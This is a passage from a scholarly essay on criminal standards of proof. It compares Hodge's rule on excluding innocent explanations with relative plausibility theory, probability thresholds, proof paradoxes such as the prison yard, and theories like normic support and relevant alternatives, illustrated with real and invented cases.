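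Allen and Pardo have kept to the test since. Ho's *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?* quotes it almost unchanged from their 2019 restatement of the theory. In *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* (2023), they say explicitly that a defendant's explanation can raise a reasonable doubt even if it is less plausible than the government's.

### The overlap with Hodge's rule

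Alderson told Hodge's jury that the facts must be inconsistent with any rational conclusion except guilt. If "rational" and "plausible" mean roughly the same thing, the second half of Pardo and Allen's test is Hodge's rule.

Josephson (2001), in *On the Proof Dynamics of Inference to the Best Explanation*, proposed nearly the same test and said more about which innocent explanations count. They must be real possibilities, which rules out any that break a known law of nature, involve completely unprecedented behaviour or need an extremely improbable chain of coincidences. This test is more generous to the accused than the courts are. The explanation involving a stranger with a hidden camera at the garden centre would probably pass, since thieves have used hidden cameras before, but a court would dismiss it as speculation because nothing in the evidence suggests such a stranger.

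The larger difference is that Hodge's rule applies to circumstantial evidence, whereas Pardo and Allen treat testimony as something else jurors have to explain. Jurors have to exclude innocent explanations of a witness's words, such as a mistake or a lie, just as they would for a fingerprint. Their approach removes Clark's worry that jurors would apply different standards to witnesses and circumstances. It also fills a gap in Berger's defence of the rule, because it doesn't depend on showing that inference is more dangerous than testimony.

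Pardo and Allen's no-plausible-alternative test also requires the prosecution to offer an account of guilt that is plausible in its own right. Alderson required the facts to be *consistent* with guilt, but even a very strange account can be consistent with the facts. A prosecutor who had eliminated every innocent account anyone could think of, but could offer only a bizarre account of how the accused did it, would satisfy Alderson's wording but fail Pardo and Allen's test.

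In another respect, their test may protect the accused less. The Canadian courts accept that a gap in the evidence can give a juror a reasonable doubt, even without a rival story to fill it. Under Pardo and Allen's test, a gap helps the accused only if it makes the story of guilt less plausible or an innocent one more plausible. Read literally, the test would require jurors to convict if the story of guilt remained plausible but weakly supported and nobody had a specific innocent story, even though a plausible story of guilt can still leave a reasonable doubt.

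### Laudan's objection

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science who later turned to the law of evidence, argued in 2007 that inference to the best explanation is unsuitable as a criminal standard of proof. The best explanation may still leave a reasonable doubt, and a second-best explanation from the defence may be enough to create one. Ibrahim Isaac's case illustrates both points. His knowledge of the murder plan may well have been the best explanation of why he bought the gunman a car, but it was reasonably possible that he learned of the plan only after the shooting.

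Pardo and Allen concede Laudan's point that jurors who acquit because of a second-best explanation are not inferring the best one. But they see this as a necessary feature of the criminal standard, which deliberately makes mistaken acquittals more likely than mistaken convictions, and so lets the defence succeed with a poorer explanation. Pardo (2026), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, written for a collection in Laudan's honour, adds that lawyers can borrow a concept from the philosophy of science without keeping all its features. He also says that an explanation of guilt must be stronger than merely the best one available, which partly makes up for the weakness of the word "plausible".

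This is a fair answer to Laudan, but if jurors must acquit whenever there is a plausible innocent explanation, however much better the prosecution's explanation is, it is hard to see what is "relative" about plausibility in a criminal trial. Kolflaath (2019), in *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment*, finds it unclear what jurors are supposed to compare. In the 2019 article that prompted Kolflaath's commentary, Allen and Pardo had described the criminal test as comparative in a different sense, because jurors consider and compare the possible explanations on each side. But checking whether each explanation is plausible is different from asking how much better one is than the other.

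### Plausible but improbable

The philosopher Hylke Jellema argues in *The reasonable doubt standard as inference to the best explanation* (2020) that this difference can lead to wrong verdicts. Jellema takes the no-plausible-alternative test to mean that jurors judge each explanation on its own, by how much of the evidence it explains, how well it fits their beliefs about the world and how well its parts hold together. Pardo and Allen assume that an explanation that is more plausible in this sense is also more probable. Jellema replies that an explanation's probability also depends on its rivals.

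Suppose a woman was killed by either her husband or a stranger, and the husband is four times as likely to be the killer. The stranger then has a 20% chance of being the killer. Now witnesses report that the husband had threatened her, and such reports are ten times as likely if he killed her as if a stranger did. The odds against the stranger rise to 40 to 1, and his chance of being the killer falls to about 2.4%. But an attack by a stranger would still account for the body and the wounds, and such attacks are no rarer than before. Jellema argues that this explanation, judged on its own, is as plausible as it was, although it is now about eight times less probable.

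A defender of the test could answer that the threats are now part of the evidence, and the stranger's attack doesn't explain them. It has become an explanation with a coincidence in it, because a stranger happened to kill a woman whose husband had threatened to. That makes it less plausible by Pardo and Allen's own criteria. But to notice the coincidence, a juror has to consider what the threats say about the husband while assessing the stranger. Jellema would say that this juror is already comparing, and that the test then becomes the one he recommends:

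1. The best explanation on which the accused is guilty must be *substantially* more plausible than any explanation on which the accused is innocent.
2. There must be no good reason to think that the investigation or the trial overlooked evidence or explanations that could realistically have exonerated the accused.

The first condition develops a suggestion by the philosopher Paul Thagard. It meets Laudan's main objection by requiring an explanation to be more than slightly better than the alternatives. Laudan also objected that the words "substantially more plausible" would confuse jurors, who might read the standard in different ways. Jellema replies that every version of the standard contains a vague term, such as "sufficiently plausible" or "sufficiently probable".

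The second condition deals with what philosophers call a bad lot, a set of explanations so poor that even the best of them is bad. Suppose someone was savagely beaten to death and the only suspect has severe arthritis in his hands. His guilt is the best explanation because it is the only one, but it is a poor one. Since somebody must have killed the victim, either there is a better explanation that nobody has found or the evidence about his hands is misleading. Jellema therefore treats a bad lot as a sign that something is missing, in which case jurors should normally acquit. He discusses missing explanations more fully in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives* (2022).

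A thorough search can change this. If the killing happened on a small desert island and investigators have shown that nobody else was there, the arthritic suspect becomes the probable killer. Alderson's direction would lead to a conviction, because no other conclusion is left. The result is less clear under the no-plausible-alternative test, because jurors who judge the explanation of guilt by how easily arthritic hands could inflict the wounds would have to acquit a man who is almost certainly guilty.

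### The killing at Simonshaven

Jellema applies his test to a simplified version of a real Dutch case. Witnesses saw a recently separated couple walk into a forest near the village of Simonshaven. About an hour later the husband rang his son in a panic. The son found him there with minor injuries to his face, and the police found his wife dead on a nearby path. Somebody had fired a gun close to her face and beaten her to death with a blunt object, possibly the same gun. The husband said that a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious. He remembered little about the man beyond his light skin and average height, and stopped answering questions once he became a suspect.

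The couple's children testified that their father was jealous of their mother's new lover and owned several guns. The son said his father had repeatedly threatened her. But one of the shell casings near the body carried DNA from neither husband nor wife, and an intensive search failed to find the gun.

Under the no-plausible-alternative test, a fact-finder would first ask whether the husband's guilt is a plausible explanation. It accounts for the wife's death, his presence, the threats and the call to his son instead of the emergency services. It accounts less easily for the missing gun and the foreign DNA. The prosecution suggested that he had thrown the gun into a nearby river, but it needed that assumption only because nobody could find the gun. The DNA could have come from anybody who handled the cartridge before the husband loaded it. Neither fact makes his guilt implausible.

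The fact-finder would then consider whether an unknown attacker was responsible, which explains both awkward facts better. He would have taken his gun with him, and the DNA could be his. However, he would have had no obvious motive, and it is odd that he would beat the woman to death but leave her husband alive with minor injuries. Even so, strangers do occasionally attack people in forests, and a dazed man might well ring his son first. Jellema thinks the explanation may not be so unbelievable when considered on its own. If he is right, the no-plausible-alternative test requires an acquittal.

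Jellema's first condition requires the fact-finder to compare the two explanations. Men kill their partners far more often than strangers kill women in forests, and the husband had a motive, while the attacker had no known motive. Jellema argues that a rational fact-finder could therefore hold that the husband's guilt is substantially more plausible.

The comparison has to include the evidence that favours the husband as well as the reasons for suspecting him. To use invented figures, suppose the foreign DNA is five times as likely if a stranger killed her, and the missing gun twice as likely. If the two facts are independent, together they favour the stranger by 10 to 1. If everything else favours the husband's guilt by 1,000 to 1, the overall odds are still 100 to 1 that he did it. But if everything else favours his guilt by only 50 to 1, the overall odds are 5 to 1, and few people would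 call that proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The second condition is harder to satisfy than the first. The police had investigated a serial killer who had been active in the wider area and whose methods loosely resembled the attack. He didn't match the husband's description, his DNA didn't match any from the scene, and no phone records placed him nearby. The defence argued that the police had checked too late and that evidence might have been lost. The appeal court reasonably rejected this argument, since delay alone doesn't indicate what any lost evidence would have shown.

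The DNA on the casing gives the defence a better argument. It came from a particular person who had touched a cartridge found beside the body, and identifying that person might have exonerated the husband. If the police had traced it to someone who had sold the husband ammunition, this doubt would disappear. If they never traced it, a careful judge could find Jellema's second condition unmet, even though the husband's guilt was much the better explanation. So Simonshaven doesn't clearly separate the two tests.

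### A cup in a car boot

An invented case without such an unresolved detail shows the difference between the two tests more clearly. During a cricket club's annual dinner, somebody takes a silver cup from a table. The next morning the police find it in the boot of Peter's car, which he had left unlocked outside. Peter says that another member must have put it there as a joke. The club has a long history of such jokes, and several guests were too drunk to remember what they did. On the facts so far, jurors should acquit under either test.

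Then the police learn that a week before the dinner Peter sent a dealer a photograph of the cup and asked how much it would sell for. He owed money, and on the afternoon of the dinner he told his sister he could pay her back on Monday. The police have interviewed every guest and examined all the camera footage, and nothing suggests that they missed anything.

A joke like this is still typical of the club's members, so a juror who judges that explanation on its own will find it as plausible as before. Peter would then be acquitted under the no-plausible-alternative test, as Jellema reads it, but found guilty under Jellema's own test. If theft was originally four times as probable as a joke, and the new facts together are 50 times as likely if he stole the cup as if he was joking, the odds are now 200 to 1 that he stole it.

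Jellema's verdict is clearly better, but Hodge's rule also leads to it. Courts that apply the rule require jurors to test an innocent explanation against all the evidence together. The joker would have had to pick, by chance, the one member who had been planning to sell the cup. The High Court of Australia criticised the judges who had considered "Mr X" apart from the evidence against Steven Hillier, and Jellema finds the same kind of isolated judgment in the no-plausible-alternative test. Jellema's criticism therefore applies more to a literal reading of Pardo and Allen than to Hodge's rule as judges use it.

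The tests can also differ in the other direction. Suppose there was no message to a dealer, and the police found the cup in a garage that Peter shares with his brother Alan, who was also at the dinner. Peter's guilt is just plausible enough to count, and Alan's falls just short because he has never been in debt. The jurors convict Peter under the no-plausible-alternative test but acquit him under Jellema's, because his guilt is hardly more plausible than Alan's.

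Pardo and Allen can avoid this result. They hold that the defence's explanation doesn't have to be as good as the prosecution's, so Alan's guilt can raise a doubt at a level well below the one Peter's guilt has to reach, and Peter is acquitted. But their reply then depends on how far apart the two levels are, which is much the same question as how much better "substantially" better has to be.

### Several innocent explanations at once

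Both tests can mislead a juror when there are several alternative suspects, as in Hodge's own case. Four other people were in the lane when the woman was killed. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Hodge killed her and a 5% chance for each of the others. Hodge is then 16 times as likely to be guilty as any one of them. A juror who compares Hodge with each of the four in turn might find every alternative too weak to matter, and convict a man who has a 20% chance of being innocent.

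The remedy is to treat "one of the other four did it" as a single explanation. Pardo and Allen's account allows this, because they think the dispute between the parties determines how detailed an explanation has to be. Hodge's jury had to decide whether he was the killer, and if he wasn't, it didn't matter which of the others was. Alderson's wording deals with the problem more simply. He spoke of any other rational *conclusion*, and "somebody else in the lane killed her" is one conclusion, however many people might have done it.

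Günther and Friedrich reach a similar result with mathematics. They measure how well an account *S* explains the evidence *E* by how much more probable the evidence is if the account is true, and multiply this by how probable the account was beforehand:

P(S | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E)] × P(S)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In their version of Simonshaven, a killing by the husband and a killing by the attacker would explain the evidence about equally well, so which is more probable depends on how common each kind of killing is. The verdict depends on the overall probability of guilt rather than on a comparison of two stories. A defence lawyer can therefore point out weaknesses in the prosecution's case without offering an alternative story, which fits the principle that the accused has nothing to prove.

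They also complain that defenders of a test like Jellema's never say what it means for one account to be "much better" than another. They instead propose a threshold for the probability of guilt, based on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Pardo considers such precision an illusion. He argues that if judges could determine exactly whether the evidence met the standard, juries would have nothing left to do. In most cases that reach an American jury, either verdict is legally reasonable. This explains why the law tolerates a vague standard, but it doesn't help jurors apply it.

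### Whether probability and plausibility compete

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that the two theories describe the same reasoning at different levels. Saying that a computer sorts numbers, for example, doesn't conflict with describing the procedure it uses to sort them. On this view, Pardo and Allen describe the task that jurors perform, and probability theory supplies a procedure for performing it. If jurors' judgments of plausibility are consistent with one another, don't depend on the order in which they consider the evidence and never count the same evidence twice, then "relative plausibility" is the odds of one explanation against the other given all the evidence.

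If Lazic is right, Jellema's gap between plausibility and probability disappears, because the husband's threats would automatically lower the relative plausibility of a stranger's guilt. But Lazic describes a ratio, and Pardo and Allen's no-plausible-alternative test for criminal trials is not a ratio. Lazic's account fits their civil standard and Jellema's first condition much better.

Lazic also compares the prosecution's explanation only with the one that the defence puts forward, whereas Hodge's rule requires the prosecution to exclude every reasonable explanation consistent with innocence. Lazic says that the defence must offer a substantive alternative instead of merely asserting that the accused is not guilty, but criminal courts impose no such duty. If Hodge's lawyer had accused only one of the four others, the odds would have been 16 to 1 in favour of guilt, because the calculation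 would have left out the other three. Coughlan, whose house exploded, would also have been at a disadvantage, because he thought somebody had tried to kill him and never suggested the electrical fault that led to his acquittal.

Lazic does offer a way to allow for missing evidence, the subject of Jellema's second condition. If the prosecution has proved motive, threats and opportunity but nobody has found a body, he suggests weakening the evidence by raising its likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a ratio of 1,000 shrinks to about 32. The method makes incomplete evidence count for less, as it should, but Lazic concedes that the power may be hard to choose. The method also doesn't identify what is missing. Jurors in a case without a body need to ask whether the victim could still be alive, and a general discount gives them no reason to do so.

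### What becomes of Hodge's rule

If Pardo and Allen are right about how people reason from evidence, their theory justifies Hodge's rule better than the old distrust of inference did. On their account, a fact supports guilt only to the extent that guilt explains it better than other explanations would, so jurors have to look for other explanations. Because this is equally true of testimony, the theory justifies the content of the rule but removes the reason for confining it to circumstantial evidence. The rule would then be unnecessary as a separate standard of proof, because the prosecution must already exclude plausible innocent explanations in every case.

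Judges may still need to tell jurors about the rule. Pardo and Allen mainly describe how jurors reason, and people who naturally reason by explanation may still do it badly. Jellema cites psychological research in which people who considered one explanation alone often overestimated its probability and failed to ask whether the evidence for it would also support a rival. Comparing explanations takes more effort, so people often avoid it. This is a more direct argument for an instruction than any Berger gave. If jurors also assume that the lawyers have mentioned every explanation worth considering, somebody needs to tell them that they are allowed to think of others.

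The theory implies a broader instruction than Alderson's. A judge would tell jurors to ask what else could explain the evidence, including each witness's testimony, and to acquit if any innocent explanation is reasonable in light of everything they have heard. This might have helped Gilbert Merritt, since Alderson's direction would not have applied to the acquaintance's testimony that Merritt had confessed. A juror looking for another explanation of that testimony could have wondered whether the police had pressured the acquaintance.

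## Why a high probability of guilt may not exclude innocence

Hodge's rule sets no numerical threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but many theorists of evidence do. On their view, the prosecution has proved its case once the probability of guilt, given all the evidence, passes a threshold they usually put between 90% and 99%.

Excluding innocent explanations makes guilt more probable, so the exclusion rule and a probability threshold usually lead to the same verdict, but each can allow a conviction that the other would not. Jurors who exclude explanations one by one may convict when the total risk of error is still high. If they rely on a threshold instead, they may convict someone when no evidence bears on whether he in particular is guilty.

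### The same risk, divided differently

Suppose a violin disappears from a locked school music room. The evidence makes it 95% probable that Nadia, a teacher, took it. The only other person who could have taken it is the caretaker, with a probability of 5%. Now suppose another violin disappears from a concert hall. It is 95% probable that Owen, an usher, took it, but any of 500 people in the audience could have done so, each with a probability of 0.01%.

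A threshold for the probability of guilt treats Nadia and Owen alike, but a juror who examines the alternatives one at a time may not. A juror who disregards any explanation with a probability below 1% would acquit Nadia because of the caretaker, but would convict Owen because no one in the audience reaches 1%. Yet if courts convicted 1,000 people in each position, about 50 in each group would be innocent. The same juror would convict even if there were sixty innocent explanations at 0.9% each, which together would make the accused more likely innocent than guilty.

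Nadia and Owen should therefore get the same verdict. If a 5% risk is too high for her, it is too high for him.

The juror can correct the mistake by treating "somebody in the audience took it" as one explanation, as with the four other people in the lane near Liverpool. That is harder if the 500 explanations are unrelated, such as a borrowed key, a mislabelled case and a wrong date in a register. The only description that covers them all is "Owen is innocent for some reason", and a juror who asks whether this is improbable enough is applying a threshold. So Hodge's rule can't be the whole of the criminal standard if jurors apply it to one explanation at a time. Although one reasonable innocent explanation is always enough for a reasonable doubt, many explanations that are individually too weak to matter can also create one together.

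The police still have a reason to treat the two cases differently before trial. They can question the caretaker, and if he was abroad that week, the case against Nadia becomes overwhelming. Clearing one member of the audience would barely change the case against Owen, so failing to question the caretaker is a worse lapse than failing to question any one concertgoer. This is a reason to investigate Nadia's case further, but it doesn't justify convicting Owen.

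### The prison yard

The best-known example of the opposite problem comes from Nesson's *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences* (1979). Smith's *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof* gives a version with 100 prisoners in an exercise yard. Ninety-nine of them attack and kill a guard, apparently according to a plan. The other prisoner seems shocked and takes no part, but later mingles with the rest. The authorities pick one of the 100 at random and try him for murder. Everyone accepts these facts, and there is no other evidence.

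The probability of his guilt is 99%, well above that for Nadia or Owen, yet many people are reluctant to convict him. Hodge's rule gives them a reason. The prosecution's own evidence shows that one prisoner was innocent, and nothing in it suggests that the defendant isn't that prisoner. His innocence requires no coincidence and is hard to call speculation. Raising the threshold to 99.5% would lead to an acquittal here, but the same problem would arise in a yard with 1,000 prisoners and one bystander.

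Nesson argues that the reasonable doubt standard does not allow jurors to go directly from an "aggregate likelihood" to guilt in a particular case. He considers whether the accused's failure to explain himself could supply the missing proof. In *United States v. Gainey* (1965), the judge told the jury that it could infer from a man's presence at an illegal still that he was operating it, unless he explained his presence to the jury's satisfaction. Nesson objects that this lets the prosecution use the man's silence to complete a case it has not proved, when he is entitled to say nothing until it has. In the prison yard, an explanation would not help, because the innocent prisoner could say only that he had stood aside, and each of the other 99 could say the same.

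Defenders of a threshold can reply that a court has to weigh the harm of convicting the innocent against the harm of acquitting the guilty. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court does less harm by convicting whenever the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Maimonides's figure of a thousand gives a threshold of about 99.9%. A court using that threshold would acquit the prisoner, but it would convict him if the yard held 2,000 prisoners and only one was a bystander. On this view, anyone who would acquit however large the yard was would let thousands of murderers go to spare one innocent man.

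This is a serious reply, because every court that convicts on ordinary evidence also convicts some innocent people. But the reply makes it harder to understand why many people who would acquit the prisoner would convict him if a guard in a watchtower had seen him strike a blow, even if they thought such witnesses were right only 95% of the time. Philosophers call this puzzle the proof paradox. Some think the guard's evidence provides something a high percentage cannot, but they disagree about what.

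### Surviving tests

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an early answer in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). He argued that lawyers do not use probability in the mathematical sense. On his account, evidence supports a conclusion to the extent that it rules out ways the conclusion could be false. A proportion does not rule out any of them, so in his view it gives the conclusion no support.

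In *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, Gardiner adapts Cohen's most famous example. The organisers of a rodeo sell 40 seats but count 100 spectators, so they sue randomly chosen spectators for getting in without paying. Each is 60% likely to have done so, which ought to be enough in a civil case. But the organisers haven't checked anything about any particular spectator, such as whether he has a record of paying or whether anyone saw him climb the fence. In the prison yard example, examining the prisoner's clothes for blood or looking at film of where he was standing would be this kind of check, because it could show that he wasn't involved.

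Probabilists answer that a test is just evidence with a high likelihood ratio. Film of the prisoner striking the guard is strong evidence against him because such film would rarely exist if he were innocent. But tests can be wrong, since the film might show a man who looks like him. If a series of tests raises the probability of his guilt to 99%, the risk of convicting an innocent man is the same as when the court relied only on the proportion of prisoners who took part in the attack.

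Cohen's own scale also has a serious fault, because it does not account for the way doubts about separate facts accumulate, as they do along a chain of inferences. He held that if the prosecution proves each of two facts to some degree, it has proved both together to the lower of those degrees.

Cohen was more convincing when he distinguished how strongly evidence favours a conclusion from how much evidence there is. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence its "weight". Gardiner illustrates the distinction with a supporter of the Democrats on the night of an American election. One website puts the party's chance of winning the House of Representatives at 75%, based mainly on that morning's surveys. Another, which also has turnout figures, exit surveys and early counts, puts it at 65%. Gardiner thinks the supporter can rationally be more pleased by the second figure,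 because it rests on much more evidence. That seems wrong, because the supporter should believe the better-informed estimate, which gives the Democrats a lower chance of winning.

Weight also matters because an estimate based on little evidence is more likely to change when more arrives. A court that can obtain blood tests or film has good reason not to rely on a count of prisoners alone. A probabilist can accept this by requiring reasonably complete evidence as well as a high probability of guilt. That requirement would explain an acquittal in most real cases resembling the prison yard, where somebody has probably failed to look for evidence, but not in a case where the police have looked everywhere and the count is the only evidence anyone can ever have.

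### Relevant alternatives

Gardiner's own answer adapts a theory of knowledge. A man at a zoo looks at a striped animal and says it is a zebra. He knows this only if his evidence rules out the relevant alternatives, such as an okapi, which zoos keep. He doesn't have to rule out a mule painted with stripes, because that possibility is too remote. The theory has the same structure as Hodge's rule, and Gardiner supports it with a passage from an American legal encyclopedia that repeats Alderson's words almost exactly.

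On this account, each higher standard of proof requires the evidence to address a wider range of possible errors. Suppose a woman claims that a man made an agreement with her, which he denies. The ordinary possibilities are that she misunderstood him or remembers wrongly. A signed contract addresses those, and Gardiner thinks it would normally satisfy the civil standard. But she might have forged the signature, so the intermediate standard of "clear and convincing" evidence requires something more, perhaps testimony from his secretary that he said he meant to sign. To prove the agreement beyond reasonable doubt, she must also address the possibility that the secretary is lying to help her, which a notary's record of the signing would do. The woman, the secretary and the notary could still be conspiring, but a court may ignore that possibility as fanciful.

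Whether a possibility is remote depends largely on what actually happens. If police officers often plant drugs, jurors who dismiss that possibility are making a mistake, however far-fetched it seems to them. Gardiner points out that officers who plant drugs only occasionally, and only to convict people they believe are dangerous, also damage other prosecutions. They make planted evidence a reasonable possibility, and one that is very hard to exclude, even in trials where nobody planted anything. There was a reasonable possibility that evidence had been planted on anyone arrested by Sergeant Watts's officers in Chicago, whether or not the jury recognised it.

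An explanation also isn't reasonable just because a juror has thought of it. Gardiner describes a woman who accuses a celebrity of a sexual attack. Her therapist's notes show that she named him ten years earlier, before he was famous, so she is very unlikely to have invented the story recently for money. But a juror who reads the notes may think of a stranger explanation, that she has been obsessed with him all her life and invented the story back then. The notes fit this explanation and make it more probable than it was, so it can feel like a discovery, but it may still be far too remote to matter. Jurors who follow Alderson's direction and search hard for other explanations are especially likely to mistake a remote one for a reasonable one.

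In the prison yard case, Gardiner would say that this prisoner's possible innocence is relevant and that the number of attackers does not address it. A probabilist will ask why it is relevant, since its probability is only 1% and jurors dismiss likelier possibilities when they trust a single eyewitness. If remoteness depends on how often things happen, the prisoner's innocence looks remote, and the account becomes a probability threshold after all. To avoid this, Gardiner has to say what else remoteness depends on. Gardiner mentions several candidates, including what is normal, what a good investigator would check and what is morally important, but does not choose among them.

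Owen's case is another difficulty. The possibility involving each member of the audience may be remote enough to ignore, yet together these possibilities leave a 5% risk. Gardiner treats excluding relevant alternatives as a necessary condition of proof, so adding a limit on the total risk would be consistent with the account. But one of the account's main attractions is meant to be that it doesn't rely on numbers.

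The philosopher Sarah Moss reaches a similar result by arguing that legal proof requires knowledge. On her account, jurors can't know that the accused is guilty until they have ruled out every live possibility that he is innocent. She adds a moral rule, under which people should keep in mind that an individual may be an exception to a statistical generalisation. A juror who follows this rule has to consider that this prisoner may be the one who stood aside, which the count can't rule out.

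Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's account depends crucially on this moral rule and should be rejected. Gardiner objects that a conscientious juror keeps the exception in mind and so lacks knowledge, but the exception may not be relevant for a careless juror who never thinks of it. The careless juror might then know that the prisoner is guilty and could properly convict him. A probabilist can add that a moral duty to remember an exception doesn't make the exception more probable.

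### Doubts that need a story

Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* begins by distinguishing mistakes that need explaining from those that don't. In a lottery with 100 tickets, ticket 72 will probably lose, but if it wins, nobody looks for a special reason, because some ticket had to win. If a man sees what looks like a sheep in a field and there is no sheep, his mistake must have an explanation, such as a dog in disguise or a trick of the light.

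Smith calls the relation in the second example *normic support*. Evidence normically supports a conclusion if the evidence being true and the conclusion false would require more explanation than both being true. He proposes that courts should convict only if the evidence as a whole normically supports guilt.

In the later paper Smith describes the same idea in terms of doubts. Suppose a guard finds unpaid-for goods in a shopper's bag. Anyone who doubts that she stole them has to explain how they got there, perhaps by saying that someone planted them or that they fell in when she bumped into a shelf. Smith calls this an active doubt. A doubt about the prisoner in the yard is passive, because he may just happen to be the one who didn't join in. On Smith's account every passive doubt is reasonable, so the prisoner goes free. The watchtower guard's testimony would change that, because there would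 have to be a reason if it was wrong.

Normic support can't be enough for a conviction, and Smith doesn't claim that it is. If Hodge was innocent, there was presumably some explanation for why he buried money some hours after the murder. But the explanation might have been quite ordinary, and the jury acquitted him. Smith also recognises a problem like the one in Owen's case. Eyewitnesses can go wrong in so many ways that it may be fairly likely that something misled a particular witness, even though nobody can say what. He takes this as a reason to require a high probability of guilt as well as normic support.

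Smith says that on that combined test, a doubt is reasonable if it is passive, or if it is active and its probability reaches a set level. Jurors have to apply the level to all the active doubts together for the two descriptions to match. Otherwise, 500 unlikely stories that each fell below the level would leave no reasonable doubt, even if the total risk was too high.

The most controversial consequence of Smith's account is that a cold hit can never justify a conviction by itself, however small the odds of a chance match. In a cold hit, the police find a suspect only by searching a database for a DNA match with a sample from the crime scene. If the suspect is innocent, a laboratory may have mixed up the samples, but he may also just happen to share the profile, so a passive doubt remains. Even the match in *Beausoleil* would have failed this test on its own. A cold hit can still help to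 support a conviction together with other evidence, for example that the suspect lied about where he was at the time.

Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if cold hits lack normic support, so does virtually all other evidence used at trial. Like a cold hit, an eyewitness identification matches features of the criminal with features of the accused, and somebody else may share them. Smith replies that his account draws finer distinctions. The objection is weak when a witness names a neighbour she has known for years, since a mistake would need explaining. It is stronger when she picks out a stranger after a brief glimpse of the criminal, who may just have looked like him.

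Smith also describes a weaker version of the test, which evidence passes if an innocent explanation would *very probably* involve a special story. DNA evidence would pass because laboratory errors are much more common than chance matches, but the prison yard evidence would still fail. This version gives more sensible results, but it does so by bringing probability back into the test.

The probabilist's best reply to Smith is that an explanation for the mistake does nothing for an innocent person in prison. Suppose one court convicts 1,000 people on testimony that is right 90% of the time, and another convicts 1,000 on statistics that are right 99% of the time. The first court imprisons about 100 innocent people and the second about 10. Smith admits that he has not given a principled account of why the law should care about normic support, and without one, the 90 additional wrongful convictions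 are hard to justify.

*Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* argues that neither normic risk nor relevant alternatives meets all the requirements of a legal standard of proof, and suggests looking to values instead. That seems the more promising direction for the prison yard. In fairness, a court that convicts someone should be able to tell him what shows that *he* did it. If it can only tell him that he was in the yard with 99 murderers, it has given him no fact that would have been different had he stood aside. People may reasonably disagree about how many murderers a court should release for the sake of this fairness.

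The philosopher Lewis Ross observes that almost all views that find a general defect in bare statistics reject them in both civil and criminal cases, though some allow evidence such as DNA where the chance of error is minute. An exception for DNA is sensible in practice, but anyone who makes it has accepted that bare statistics can exclude innocence if the chance of error is small enough.

### Explanations that nobody has thought of

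So far, the list of innocent explanations has been complete, but jurors usually have only those that the lawyers offer and any they think of themselves. Coughlan's jury could have excluded every explanation that he and the prosecution suggested without considering an electrical fault.

In the philosophy of science, this is part of the bad lot problem. A scientist who picks the best of five theories has shown only that it is better than the other four. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the scientist must already think the truth is probably among the five to believe the chosen theory. Jellema argues that the problem is wider than people have supposed and affects anyone who judges guilt, whether by comparing explanations or calculating probabilities.

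Probability theory appears to avoid the problem, because the accused is either guilty or innocent and the two probabilities must add up to 100%. But nobody can say how well "innocent" predicts the evidence without thinking of particular ways of being innocent. Bayesians therefore add a *catch-all* hypothesis, which says that none of the listed explanations is true. If *G* is guilt, *D* is the defence's explanation and *C* is the catch-all, the probability of the evidence *E* is:

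P(E) = P(G) × P(E | G) + P(D) × P(E | D) + P(C) × P(E | C)

Suppose jurors give 60% to guilt, 30% to the defence's explanation and 10% to a catch-all for explanations they have not thought of. They then hear evidence that has a probability of 50% if the accused is guilty and 1% if the defence is right. Guilt is now 100 times as probable as the defence's explanation, but whether it is probable enough to convict depends on the catch-all. If the evidence has a probability of 1% under the catch-all, the probability of guilt is 98.7%. If it has a probability of 50%, the probability of guilt is 85%. Jurors cannot choose between these figures, because they would have to know how well the explanations they have not thought of would predict the evidence.

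The 10% is just as hard to justify. When somebody thinks of a new explanation, its probability has to come out of the catch-all. Jurors who had reserved only 0.1% for the catch-all could give the electrical fault no more than 0.1%, however good an explanation it turned out to be. If they had reserved 50%, they could hardly have convicted anyone.

Reasoning by explanation has a different problem. Someone who comes home to a broken lock and an empty jewellery box can explain both by a burglary. "Something else happened" explains nothing, so it will always rank below a burglary, and even below a ridiculous explanation. For the same reason, it can never count as a plausible innocent explanation under Pardo and Allen's no-plausible-alternative test, even when it is quite likely to be true.

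### When to suspect a missing explanation

Jellema concludes that jurors should ask separately whether they have good reason to believe that a plausible innocent explanation is missing from their list, rather than try to include unknown explanations in it. If they do, guilt is not proved, however well it compares with the other explanations they know. Otherwise, they may treat the list as complete. The bare possibility that an explanation is missing is never enough, because it exists in every case, as Shaw recognised when he excluded "mere possible doubt".

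Failing to find an alternative explanation is evidence that no plausible one exists, even if nobody knows what it would be. If the chance that one exists is initially 20%, a thorough search that would find it nine times in ten but turns up nothing lowers that chance to about 2.4%. A careless search that would find it only one time in five lowers it to only about 17%. These figures are invented, and jurors could rarely supply real ones, but they show why a failure to find another explanation means little until somebody describes the search.

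The legal philosopher Amalia Amaya thinks the quality of the search determines whether a court may rely on its list of explanations. On Jellema's reading, she would allow this only if the investigators were open-minded, persistent and willing to change their minds. Jellema responds with two invented detectives. One is lazy and biased. At a jewellery shop, the staff have already caught the robber, who confesses, and they show her film of the robbery. She takes some sloppy statements and leaves. The other detective is clever and hard-working, but her murder case is full of conflicting witnesses and misleading traces. She has a good suspect and can't think of an alternative, yet she can't see how the evidence fits together. Jellema thinks only the lazy detective may safely assume that she has missed nothing.

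Jellema is right about the good detective, since effort can't guarantee success. He is less convincing about the lazy one. A confession and a film can look conclusive partly because nobody has questioned them, and some confessions are false. Jellema partly allows for this, accepting that evidence may seem to leave no alternatives only because nobody spent enough time examining it, and leaving open whether a belief formed that way is justified.

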